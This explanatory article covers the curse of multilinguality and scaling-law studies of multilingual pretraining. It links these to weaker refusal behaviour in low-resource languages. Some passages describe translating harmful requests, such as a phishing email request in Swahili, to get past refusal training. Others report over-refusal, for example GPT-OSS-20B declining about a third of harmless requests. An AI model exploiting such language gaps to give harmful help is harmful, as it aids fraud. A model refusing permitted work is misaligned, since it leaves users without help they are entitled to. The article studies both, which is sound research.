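# The curse of multilinguality and weaker safety behaviour in low-resource languages

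## What are the two findings, and which terms are needed to follow them?

The curse of multilinguality is the drop in per-language performance when developers train a language model of fixed size on more languages. A language model is a program that predicts text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the effect in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, after training models on sets of 7 to 100 languages. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved performance, especially in languages with little text. Beyond 15, performance fell across all languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was about four percentage points lower with 100 languages than with 7. For example, if a developer takes a question-answering model small enough to fit on a phone and retrains it at the same size on 100 languages instead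 of 7, a French user may find that it now occasionally misreads a question.

A separate body of research concerns refusals. Developers teach chat models to decline requests for help with crimes, weapons and the like, and many models decline less reliably when the request comes in a language with little training text. Someone who asks for a phishing email in English gets a refusal; the same request in Swahili may produce the email. In the three models that Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested, refusals of harmful requests were about half as common in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. People with no bad intent run into related failures. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, cite a model that recommended toxic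 local products to Hausa speakers as safe for humans. (Strictly, that is a false answer and not a missed refusal, but it belongs to the same pattern of weaker protection.)

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) compared eight open models and found almost no refusal gap in some and a clear one in others. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave unsafe answers most often in English.

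### Stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. Developers feed the model a very large body of text, much of it from web pages, split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model predicts a token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. Most of a model's knowledge of languages comes from this stage, and the developer chooses how much of the text is in each language. The mix can be lopsided. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 774 training runs, notes that only 8% of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were in languages other than English.

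A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer by training it on pairs of requests and good responses. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual objective, in which the model still predicts tokens, with the request as context, but only its predictions of the response count towards the training loss.

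Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones. Some of it works like instruction tuning, with a refusal as the good response. Another common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to give responses that the second model predicts people will prefer. Developers often combine instruction tuning and safety training. For example, the preference data that Shen and colleagues used covers both helpfulness and safety.

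Models learn to refuse harmful requests in this last stage, which happens mostly in English. Developers designed most safety-training methods for English and other languages with plentiful data, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. Neuwinger and colleagues list some practical reasons why safety data in other languages stays scarce. Native speakers willing to do the work are expensive and slow to recruit, and safety-trained language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. A model's training data may therefore include millions of Swahili words but no refusals in Swahili.

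The two findings also rest on separate evidence because they concern different stages. Conneau and colleagues measured the curse in models that filled in hidden words and had no safety training, so their experiments could not have shown a loss of refusals.

### Loss, capacity and transfer

Loss is the average error of a model's token predictions, and lower is better. For a text of T tokens, the usual formula is

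loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69; at one quarter the loss is about 1.39. Different languages split into tokens differently, which makes raw losses hard to compare between them, and Longpre and colleagues use a version that corrects for the vocabulary.

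Capacity is how much a model can learn and store. Researchers usually approximate it by the number of parameters, N, as Conneau and colleagues do. The scaling law in *ATLAS*, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and its data, shows where capacity enters:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their training runs. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as D, the effective amount of training text, grows. D counts text in the language of interest plus text in other languages, weighted by how much it helps. A model can therefore do badly in a language because the model is too small or because the text is too scarce, and a bad score alone is not enough to tell which.

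Some papers use the word "capacity" more loosely. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), a study of models that rewrite informal spelling in standard form, uses it to cover fewer effective parameters per language, less training time per language, and harm from one language to another. Its experiments do not separate their effects. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the room needed to represent languages well, under the paper's own definition of "well", grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 languages to 100 takes as much extra room as going from 100 to 1,000. The mathematics alone therefore does not imply that a hundred languages must overfill a model, but real models in the same paper still showed the curse.

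Training a model in one language can improve its performance in another, which is called cross-lingual transfer, or harm it, which is called interference. Longpre and colleagues measure both with a single score. They train a model on a target language alone for 42 billion tokens and record its loss. They then train another model on an even mix of the target and a second language, and count the tokens it needs to reach the same loss. If the second language neither helped nor hurt, the mixed model would need 84 billion tokens, because half of its text is in the other language. The score is the number of tokens saved relative to 84 billion, divided by 42 billion. A mixed model that needs 63 billion tokens scores +0.5, which is transfer, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5, which is interference. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese help each other on this measure, while Urdu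 and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language considered. A shortage of capacity is only one possible cause of a negative score.

### Resource tiers

Researchers sort languages by how much text exists for training. Developers rarely publish the language mix of a particular model, so Aziz and colleagues go by each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl describes its data as a primary source, usually after others have filtered it, for many large language models. The tiers are:

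- high-resource, above 1% (English and Japanese);
- medium-resource, 0.1 to 1% (Hindi and Thai);
- low-resource, below 0.1% (Swahili and Yoruba).

These categories are rough. The share counts web pages, regardless of length, by the main language that Common Crawl's automatic detector assigns to them. The top tier is also very wide, since it includes both English, at 46.3%, and Japanese, at 4.3%, in the 2021 figures that *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) reproduces.

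Languages near the border between two tiers can fall in different tiers on different lists. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) classes Bengali as medium-resource by its share of Common Crawl, but as low-resource when listing the languages of MultiJail, a safety benchmark. Other criteria change the order of the languages. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) divides a language's share of websites by its native speakers' share of the world population. By this measure Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers but 0.04% of websites, is low-resource and ranks slightly below Swahili. The same paper notes that no universal cutoff exists, and *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a literature survey, found that papers use a range of criteria, some of them social and political. The Common Crawl tiers apply below unless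 a study sets its own.

### Counting refusals

Suppose that testers put 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to a model in each of three languages. The numbers are made up.

| Language | Harmful: refused | Harmful: unsafe answer | Harmful: neither | Harmless: refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 87 |
| B | 45 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| C | 45 | 15 | 40 | 42 | 3 |

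The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and it should be reported separately for harmful and harmless requests. In language A, the model declines 90% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Researchers have to decide what counts as declining. When Aziz and colleagues checked their results by hand, they counted a reply as an answer if it gave substantial parts of what the user had asked for, even if it included warnings.

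The unsafe-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with unsafe content. It is 8% in A, 35% in B and 15% in C. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the only "attack" is a translation. The unsafe-answer and refusal rates can add up to less than 100%, because a model can also misunderstand the request or produce unusable text, as often happens in languages it handles poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi replies that an automatic judge had labelled non-harmful. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals and 51.5% were deflections over language or failures to produce a proper answer. A low unsafe-answer rate can therefore mean that the model was too weak in the language to produce unsafe content.

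Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and any measure that ignores it favours a model that refuses everything. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave almost no unsafe answers in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, but it refused about a third of the harmless requests in one of their two test sets. The true figure may be lower, because human raters agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

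Selectivity is the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless refusal rate, in percentage points. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses at random. Languages B and C have the same harmful refusal rate, but selectivity in C is only 3 because the model refuses harmless requests there nearly as often as harmful ones. C's lower unsafe-answer rate is therefore not good evidence that the model is safer in C than in B. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which refused 41.4% of harmful requests in Sinhala and 43.5% in Yoruba. It refused 11.6% of harmless requests in Sinhala but 39.8% in Yoruba, so its selectivity was 29.8 in Sinhala and 3.7 in Yoruba.

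### The dilution hypothesis

The two findings may be linked because all of a model's languages share a fixed number of parameters. If languages compete for this capacity, those with the least text probably get the least of it, since they contribute the fewest corrections during training. Safety training then adds a further behaviour, mostly in English, which can reach Yoruba only through cross-lingual transfer. This transferred behaviour might be weakest where the model has the least capacity. The curse of multilinguality and the refusal gap would then be the same effect, appearing in both ordinary performance and refusals.

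This is a hypothesis, and it goes beyond the original idea. Conneau and colleagues used "capacity dilution" to explain falling accuracy in language tasks. Here dilution means that a behaviour weakens because other tasks learned in the same training compete for capacity.

Two other explanations, poor coverage and forgetting, predict weak refusals in much the same languages. Coverage is the extent to which training data, here mostly safety data, includes a given language. Poor coverage would produce a refusal gap in a model of any size, because nobody trained the model to refuse in Yoruba, for example. Despite the similar name, Neuwinger and colleagues use "curse of safe multilinguality" to mean this scarcity of safety data. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much usefulness a model loses in each language through safety training, and its results hint at the effect of coverage.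 Llama 3.3 lost less in Thai, probably because Thai is the only non-English language in the study that the model officially supports. Forgetting is the loss of an earlier behaviour through later training on something else, as when a developer adapts a finished chat model to a new language and some of its refusals disappear.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns created by English safety training. Either limited model capacity or too few training examples could produce this weak connection. The paper reports only a correlation, so it does not establish the cause.

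The hypothesis is attractive because the world's languages look like a natural experiment, an undesigned situation where a cause varies in a way that lets researchers estimate its effect. Yoruba, for example, has less text than Japanese for reasons unrelated to research on refusals. But languages with little text usually have little safety data too, so capacity and coverage tend to vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

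## How much does each language lose when a model of fixed size learns more of them?

The loss depends mainly on how much training text the language has and how large the model is. Adding languages to a model usually worsens its performance in a language with plenty of text, but can improve it in a language with very little, because the model also learns from the others. Early experiments on small models showed large losses, but experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters suggest that a fairly modest increase in size can prevent them.

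### The first measurements

Conneau and colleagues ran the original experiments in 2019 on models far smaller than current chatbots. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, but the design is a good introduction to later work. The models were trained mainly on Wikipedia text. Every model learned English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu, and some learned more, for totals of 15, 30, 60 or 100 languages. The researchers could then compare performance in the same seven languages across all the models.

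The main test, XNLI, asks whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. Average accuracy was 71.8% when the model learned 7 languages and 67.7% when it learned 100. Adding languages improved accuracy at first, up to 15 languages, with the largest gains in Swahili and Urdu.

A comparison with single-language models shows why those two languages gained. A model trained only on Urdu Wikipedia scored 57.3% in Urdu, while the seven-language model scored 62.3%, even though it had learned the test task from English examples alone. Urdu Wikipedia is so small that pretraining on it was hardly better than starting from random parameters. English fell from 84.5% with its own model to 82.3% with the seven-language one. When the researchers switched to Common Crawl, which has much more text, Urdu's gain shrank from 5 points to 1.8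 and English's loss from 2.2 points to 1.

Larger models recovered part of the loss. Conneau and colleagues widened the model as they added languages, so that it represented each token with more numbers. A wider model with 30 languages matched the original model with 7, but an even wider one with 100 languages still fell short of it. They attributed this to the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which the model splits text. Every model had 150,000 tokens, so in the model with 100 languages, each language had few of its own. In a separate test with 100 languages, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens while keeping the total number of parameters the same raised XNLI accuracy by 2.8%.

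The final model, XLM-R, had 550 million parameters and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, and was trained on much more text. On a set of English tests it scored 91.8, against 92.8 for RoBERTa, a comparable model trained only on English. Learning 99 other languages therefore lowered its English performance only slightly, at least on these tests.

Developers can also partly decide which languages lose. During training, Conneau and colleagues drew text from each language in proportion to its number of sentences raised to a power. With a power of 1, a language with 1,000 times as many sentences as another would appear 1,000 times as often. With 0.3, the value they chose, it would appear only about 8 times as often. Higher powers helped English and French and hurt Swahili and Urdu.

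### Languages with little text and languages with plenty

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) measured gains and losses in 252 languages by training over 10,000 small models. They first trained models on one language each, using between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, to estimate how performance in that language improves with more text. They then trained models on a main language plus ten others, and calculated how much main-language text a single-language model of the same size would need to perform equally well in that language. For example, if a model trained on 1 million tokens of Yoruba and some text in ten other languages does as well in Yoruba as a Yoruba-only model trained on 1.2 million, the other languages helped as much as 20% more Yoruba text would have.

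When the main language had 1 million tokens, very roughly the length of ten novels, adding text in other languages helped the largest models as much as up to 33% more text in the main language would have, and the smallest models as much as 12% more. Raising the amount of text in other languages from 100 million tokens to 1 billion brought little or no further improvement.

The benefit disappeared as the main language's own text grew. With 10 million tokens in the main language, adding 1 billion tokens of other languages did harm in all but the largest models. With 1 billion tokens in the main language, it did harm in models of every size. The largest models performed as if they had lost 63% of their main-language text, and the smallest as if they had lost 88%. (Extra text brings diminishing returns, so a model that has lost 63% of its text is not 63% worse.)

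Chang and colleagues always added ten languages and varied the amount of text, so their study measures the effect of more foreign text rather than of more languages. Their largest models had only about 45 million parameters. The harm was smaller in larger models, so they suspected that limited capacity caused it. They also predicted that a model big enough to serve tens of high-resource languages without loss would be far too large to be practical.

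### A formula for the loss

Longpre and colleagues tested much larger models, and their results make that prediction look too pessimistic. For this part of *ATLAS*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, they trained models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters on 12 mixes of 4 to 50 languages. Each language in a mix contributed the same number of tokens. They then fitted a formula for the loss in a single language:

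L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

This is the scaling law given earlier, with L∞ in place of E and with K, the number of languages, appearing in the other two terms. The middle term is the capacity term, which depends on the number of parameters, N. The last is the data term, where D now counts only training tokens in the language of interest, so any help from other languages can enter only through K.

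Longpre and colleagues estimated φ, the exponent on the number of languages in the capacity term, at 0.11. Because φ is positive, the term grows as languages are added, which is the curse of multilinguality. Doubling the number of languages multiplies the term by 2^0.11, an increase of about 8%.

The exponent ψ does the same for the data term, and its estimated value was −0.04. A negative value means that the data term shrinks by about 3% with each doubling of the number of languages, so each language needs less text of its own to reach a given loss, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. A positive value would have meant that the languages interfered with each other and each needed more text.

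The researchers call the curse mild because φ is small and transfer offsets part of the harm. If every language needed its own separate share of the parameters, four times as many languages would require four times as many parameters. Under the fitted formula, 1.4 times as many are enough.

### Four times as many languages

Suppose a developer has a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 10 languages with 10 billion tokens each, and wants a new model that covers 40 languages with the same loss per language. If the original balance between parameters and text was efficient, the new model that takes the least compute to train has 2.8 billion parameters (1.4 times as many) and uses 274 billion tokens in total (2.74 times as many). Each language gets 6.85 billion tokens, about 32% less than before.

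These multipliers follow from keeping each term of the formula constant. With r times as many languages, the numerator of the capacity term grows by a factor of r^φ. The developer can cancel this by multiplying N by r^(φ/α), which is 1.4 for r = 4. Similarly, multiplying D by r^(ψ/β), which is about 0.685, cancels the change in the data term. Since there are four times as many languages, total tokens grow by a factor of 4 × 0.685 = 2.74.

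Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times total tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. Training four separate ten-language models of the original size would take 4 times as much compute as training one, so the shared model takes slightly less compute to train. However, because it has 1.4 times the parameters, it needs about 40% more compute per token when used, even in one of the original ten languages.

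A developer may be unable to enlarge the model, for example because it has to run on a phone. The capacity term then rises by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 16%. What happens to the data term depends on how much text the developer adds. The published multipliers imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15, which gives the following changes:

| Change with four times as many languages | Capacity term | Data term | Training compute |
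|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the parameters, 2.74 times the total tokens | unchanged | unchanged | 3.8 times |
| Same parameters, same tokens per language | up 16% | down 5% | 4 times |
| Same parameters, same total tokens | up 16% | up about 16% | unchanged |

If the developer keeps the parameter count and total tokens unchanged, each language has a quarter of its former text. Both terms, and so the part of the loss above L∞, rise by about 16%. The total loss rises by less because L∞ stays the same.

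If each language keeps the same number of tokens, the formula predicts almost no change in loss for an efficiently balanced model. Under the formula's constants, the capacity term makes up about a quarter of that model's loss above L∞ and the data term three quarters, so a 16% rise in the capacity term and a 5% fall in the data term almost cancel. In a small model that has already trained on a lot of text, limited capacity accounts for more of the remaining loss. If the capacity term made up three quarters of the loss above L∞, that loss would rise by about 11%.

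There is a separate dispute over whether real losses come mainly from limited capacity or from thinner data. But the formula suggests that a developer can add languages to a fixed-size model with little loss if there is enough text for all of them and the model is not already close to the limit of its capacity.

### Small models still lose

Two experiments from 2026 kept the amount of text per language constant while adding languages, and both still found losses in small models. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) studied models that read text as images instead of tokens, which removes the shared vocabulary that Conneau and colleagues had blamed for part of the problem. Going from 4 languages to 16 lowered an 86-million-parameter model's performance in the original four on all five sets of tests. On one set, in English, an English-only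 model scored 78.7 and the 16-language model scored 73.3.

A 307-million-parameter model trained on the same 16 languages scored 79.6 on the English tests and beat the smaller four-language model on all five sets. Extra capacity can therefore make up for the loss. But Kesen and colleagues did not train a 307-million-parameter model on four languages, so the larger model may also have scored lower with 16 languages than it would have with four.

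The second experiment tested whether developers can add capacity without making the model slower. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which store several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. Their mixture-of-experts models used one expert at a time, so adding experts increased how much the models could store but hardly changed the computation per token.

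They expanded the training mix from 12 languages to 200 and measured the loss in the original 12. The increase in loss was 83% smaller in a model with 32 experts than in an ordinary model with the same computation per token. If the ordinary model's loss had risen by 0.10, the 32-expert model's would have risen by 0.017. This tests the effect of extra capacity more directly than the comparison by Kesen and colleagues, because each kind of model serves as its own baseline. A developer with enough memory may therefore be able to avoid most of the penalty without using more computation on every answer.

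The losses can be much larger on narrower tasks. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* found that models that rewrite informal spelling did best with 2.5 languages on average, and that performance had fallen by about 40% by 12 languages. So a small exponent in a loss formula does not guarantee a small drop on every task.

The curse may also be weaker later in training. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) describes experiments that added languages after pretraining, with mathematics problems and requests to call software functions. Performance mostly improved or stayed level as the number of languages grew, and low-resource languages benefited most. The one clear exception was that the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got slightly worse at function calls after four or five languages, while models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains. The models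 had already learned their languages in pretraining, so the added data probably required less new capacity.

### Which languages help each other

The ATLAS formula accounts for the number of languages but not which ones they are, so it gives the same result whether a developer adds Portuguese or Thai to a Spanish model. To measure how much the choice matters, Longpre and colleagues also built a transfer matrix, a table of scores for how much training on one language helps or harms another. It covers 38 languages and uses the score explained earlier, where zero means no effect. MIT's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026) provides the scores as a data file, with a row for each language that a developer wants to improve and a column for each possible partner.

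English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main version of the matrix, and French for 16. A shared script was the strongest sign of a good match, followed by a shared language family. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so a typical pair interfered even when it shared a script. At −0.23, the two-language model needs about 94 billion tokens instead of 84 billion.

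The benefit is often one-sided. Across all language pairs, the correlation between the benefits in each direction was −0.11, so a developer can infer almost nothing about how much Farsi helps Chinese from how much Chinese helps Farsi. The benefits were more even between languages with the same script and family, such as French and Spanish.

The researchers measured at most 90 of the language pairs in the matrix directly. They estimated the rest with a statistical model, based on how further training a multilingual model in one language changed its loss in others. The estimates matched the measured pairs fairly well (R² = 0.85), but individual scores may still be wrong. The scores also come from models with 2 billion parameters, and interference was weaker in larger models.

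Researchers disagree about why similar languages help each other. Longpre and colleagues think a shared script helps largely by letting languages use the same tokens. In the low-resource tests by Chang and colleagues, similar grammar explained about 24% of the variation in performance, and adding vocabulary overlap and geography raised this only to 26%. The two studies differ in model size and in how they split text into tokens, so each explanation could be right in its own setting.

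Similarity doesn't always help, either. Adding ten similar languages helped a language with 1 million tokens as much as 33% more text would have, compared with 22% for ten dissimilar ones. But for languages with plenty of text, similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones. Kesen and colleagues found that adding four languages in the Latin script hurt the original languages about as much as adding four in new scripts. This is weak evidence that sharing a script doesn't help, because English was the only original language in the Latin script.

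### Limits of the estimates

The ATLAS formula for adding languages assumes that every language contributes the same number of tokens, which is rarely true of real models. An equal split can also require repeating text. Splitting 100 billion tokens evenly among 50 languages requires 2 billion tokens of Swahili, but the dataset that Longpre and colleagues used contains only about 770 million, so the model would have to train on the same Swahili text more than twice. A model learns less from repeated text than from new text, but the formula leaves this out for simplicity.

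Dag and colleagues tested their scaling law on a larger model trained on 200 languages and found that accounting for repeated text cut the law's typical error from 0.32 to 0.17. The worst predictions were for languages whose text was repeated many times in training.

The estimates are also weakest for the languages in which refusals are least reliable. Swahili and Yoruba appear only in the 50-language mix. The smaller mixes consist mostly of European and large Asian languages, so the runs provide little evidence about how going from 10 languages to 20, for example, affects Yoruba. An exponent of 0.11 is a reasonable summary for German or Hindi but could be quite wrong for Yoruba.

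An average can also hide declines in individual languages. Dag and colleagues expanded a model to more languages and examined a case where the average loss had returned to its earlier level, but many of the original languages were still worse off. The developer in the example above could follow the formula exactly and still find that the model had become worse in some of the first ten languages.

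The largest ATLAS models had about 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models in the refusal tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, is almost nine times that size. The trend so far suggests each language loses less in larger models, but nobody has fitted the formula to models as large as Llama-3.3-70B.

Finally, the formula predicts only loss, and a model's behaviour can change when its loss does not. Conneau and colleagues noticed that their models kept improving on tests after loss had stopped falling. None of the ATLAS runs measured refusals, so a constant loss as languages are added does not show that a model would still refuse a harmful request in each language.

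## Is the loss due to limited capacity, or to the data?

The data explains most of the loss, at least in the models with 1 to 3 billion parameters that researchers have tested most directly. When a developer adds languages without reducing the training text for the existing ones, the model's performance in the existing languages drops little or not at all. Limited capacity matters more in very small models. It may also matter in small commercial models, which train on far more text than the research models did.

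### What changes when a developer adds languages

Take the earlier example of a model with 2 billion parameters and 10 languages with 10 billion tokens each, and suppose that one of them is French. The developer then trains a model of the same size on 40 languages, with the same total of 100 billion tokens. If the new model is worse at French, there are at least three possible reasons:

- the same 2 billion parameters now serve four times as many languages;
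- French now has 2.5 billion tokens instead of 10 billion;
- the text in the 30 new languages may be poor, and training on it may make the whole model worse.

Interference complicates the limited-capacity explanation. Training adjusts the same parameters for every language, so a correction that improves Thai can make French worse. A model with spare capacity has more room to keep the languages separate, which is why researchers often treat interference and limited capacity as one problem. But a model that is too small needs more parameters, while one whose only problem is interference could improve if the developer divided its existing parameters among the languages.

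Each cause calls for its own comparison:

| Comparison | Cause that it tests |
|---|---|
| 40 languages with 10 billion tokens each, instead of 2.5 billion | Too little text per language |
| Clean text in the 30 new languages, instead of noisy text | Poor text |
| The step from 10 to 40 languages in a 20-billion-parameter model, instead of a 2-billion-parameter one | Too few parameters |
| 2 billion parameters divided among the languages, instead of shared by all | Interference |

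For example, if performance in French recovers once every language has 10 billion tokens, the problem was a lack of text. Each study below makes only one or two of these four comparisons.

### Adding languages without removing text

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. In one set of runs, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so every additional English token replaced a token in another language. Loss in the other languages was stable until English made up about 40% of the text, and then rose. In another set, the other languages always had 90 billion tokens in total, and English text was added to that. Their loss barely changed, even when English made up 60% of the text.

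When English made up 60% of the training data, the model was learning from 135 billion tokens of English in addition to the data in other languages. If 1.1 billion parameters had been too few for all this, performance in the other languages should have dropped, but it dropped only when English replaced some of their data. Models with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

The same researchers then raised the number of non-English languages from 25 to 400, training 3-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion tokens of the other languages. When each language's share was proportional to the amount of text available in it, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. Loss in the other large languages was also stable.

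This result is weaker than it looks because most of the 375 added languages have very little text, so they may not have needed much of the model's capacity. The experiment shows that a developer can safely add small amounts of text in hundreds of languages, but not that the model could learn 400 languages well.

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about data by another route. They trained over 100 models on 23 languages and measured the loss for whole language families, such as Romance or Slavic. Their formula for the loss in a family adds one factor to the basic scaling law:

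L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × p^(−γ),

where D is the total number of training tokens and p is the family's share of them. The part in brackets is the loss of a model trained on that family alone. The last factor is the penalty for sharing the training data with other families. For Romance languages γ was 0.080, so halving their share raises their loss by a factor of 2^0.08, or about 6%. For the Indian languages in the study γ was 0.131, and the same change raises the loss by about 10%.

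The formula includes no information about the other languages in the mix. To test this omission, He and colleagues fixed the share of Romance text and varied the proportions of Germanic and Slavic text in the rest. The loss on Romance text did not noticeably change. This result alone does not rule out limited capacity, because the total amount of competing text also stayed the same, and Germanic text might use as much capacity as Slavic text.

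Their comparison of model sizes is more informative. Some models were trained on 50 billion tokens from a single language family, and others on 50 billion tokens split equally among five. The five-family models' losses were on average 18% higher at 85 million parameters and 19% higher at 1.2 billion. If a lack of parameters had caused this penalty, it should have shrunk in the larger model. But the five-family models had only 10 billion tokens from each family, and extra parameters cannot make up for missing text.

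This also explains an apparent conflict with Chang and colleagues, who found less harm in larger models. Their models kept all their main-language text, so they could run short of capacity but not of text. The study by He and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant, so every addition removed text from the other language families.

The formula probably does not hold far beyond the models used to fit it. Taken literally, it implies that a family with a fifth of the data incurs the same percentage penalty even with unlimited text and parameters. That is hard to believe, since a fifth of an unlimited supply is also unlimited.

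Other researchers dispute the assumption that languages help each other only within a family. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) lists it as a limitation and proposes a law for individual languages that includes transfer between families. Foroutan and colleagues found evidence against it when they trained models on Slavic languages with either English or Russian as the main additional language. English worked about as well as Russian until the additional language made up more than half of the data, after which Russian was slightly better. The mix with both languages gave the lowest loss. Transfer between families does not undermine the comparison of model sizes, which depends only on measured losses.

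### Poor text in the added languages

Foroutan and colleagues repeated their runs with a mix that favoured small languages, using roughly the same power of 0.3 as Conneau and colleagues. This time, going from 25 to 400 languages raised English loss from 2.675 to 2.707, even though English still had 40 billion tokens. Loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1.

The rise in the other languages was smaller when the researchers kept the amount of text in the earlier languages constant, so part of it came from a lack of text. Foroutan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining harm to noise. Very small languages tend to have lower-quality text, and a mix that favours them makes the model train on more of it. For English, they also point to the smaller share of German and French, which help English through transfer.

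Limited capacity could also have contributed, because the model now had to learn much more about the small languages. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of noise, but it suggests that limited capacity raised English loss by at most 1.2%, the total increase after adding 375 languages. English test scores fell by about one percentage point, which was within the margin of error.

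To test the effect of quality properly, researchers need text that is equally good in every language. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language*, came close to this by translating about 54 million English educational web pages into French, German and Spanish. They then trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters on one to four of the languages, using 515 billion tokens for each model. The scores are average accuracies on several reasoning tests, in percent:

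| Training languages | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.56 | – | – |
| English, French | 54.86 | 39.80 | – |
| English, French, German | 54.39 | 38.59 | 37.09 |
| English, French, German, Spanish | 54.58 | 38.53 | 37.58 |

English performance stayed level, although its share of the training tokens fell from 100% to about 22%. French performance dropped by 1.2 points when German was added, which might be a small effect of the curse or random variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues saw no significant drop in any language.

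The English score stayed stable partly because of repetition. The English collection contains only 63 billion tokens, so the English-only model was trained on it about eight times over, and the four-language model about twice. Repeated text improves a model less, so the four-language model lost less useful English training than its smaller share of English suggests. The four languages are also closely related and have plenty of text, so the result may not hold for Thai or Yoruba.

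Another model in the same study shows how much quality can matter. It had the same size, the same four languages and the same number of training tokens, but Wang and colleagues replaced the translations with filtered web text. English accuracy was 50.5% instead of 54.6%, and accuracy in the other three languages was 1.5 to 1.9 points lower. So on these tests, changing the source of the text did more harm than adding three languages. (The tests may favour educational text, since they include school science questions.)

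The strongest claim for data quality comes from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study by DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The company trained 3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of English and one other language, for each of 13 languages. Improving the English text raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9% relative to the baseline, with gains in 12 of the 13 languages. Improving the text in both languages raised those scores by 16.9%. Better text in the other language also raised English scores by 1.2%.

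DatologyAI's experiments show that better training text improves a bilingual model. DatologyAI concludes that the curse results from correctable deficiencies in the training data, but the experiments do not establish that, because every model in these comparisons was trained on two languages. Testing for the curse would also require models trained on one language or on ten, to see whether the penalty for adding languages shrinks as the text improves.

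DatologyAI also trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, of which less than 8% was in the 13 other languages. They matched or beat several public models that had used 4 to 10 times as much training compute. This is evidence that good text can substitute for a large quantity of it. But the public models differed in many other ways, and the company again did not vary the number of languages.

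### A decline despite constant data

The best evidence that the amount of text doesn't explain the whole loss comes from the much smaller spelling model in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*. It had only 1.49 million parameters and was trained from scratch. The study covers 390 training runs on random sets of 1 to 12 languages.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement the model achieves. A score of 1 means it corrects everything, and 0 means it does no better than leaving the text unchanged. Averaged over ten languages, the score was 0.316 with two languages and 0.191 with twelve, the drop of about 40% mentioned earlier. English fell from 0.384 on its own to 0.088. No language's training examples were removed as other languages were added, so a loss of examples cannot explain the decline.

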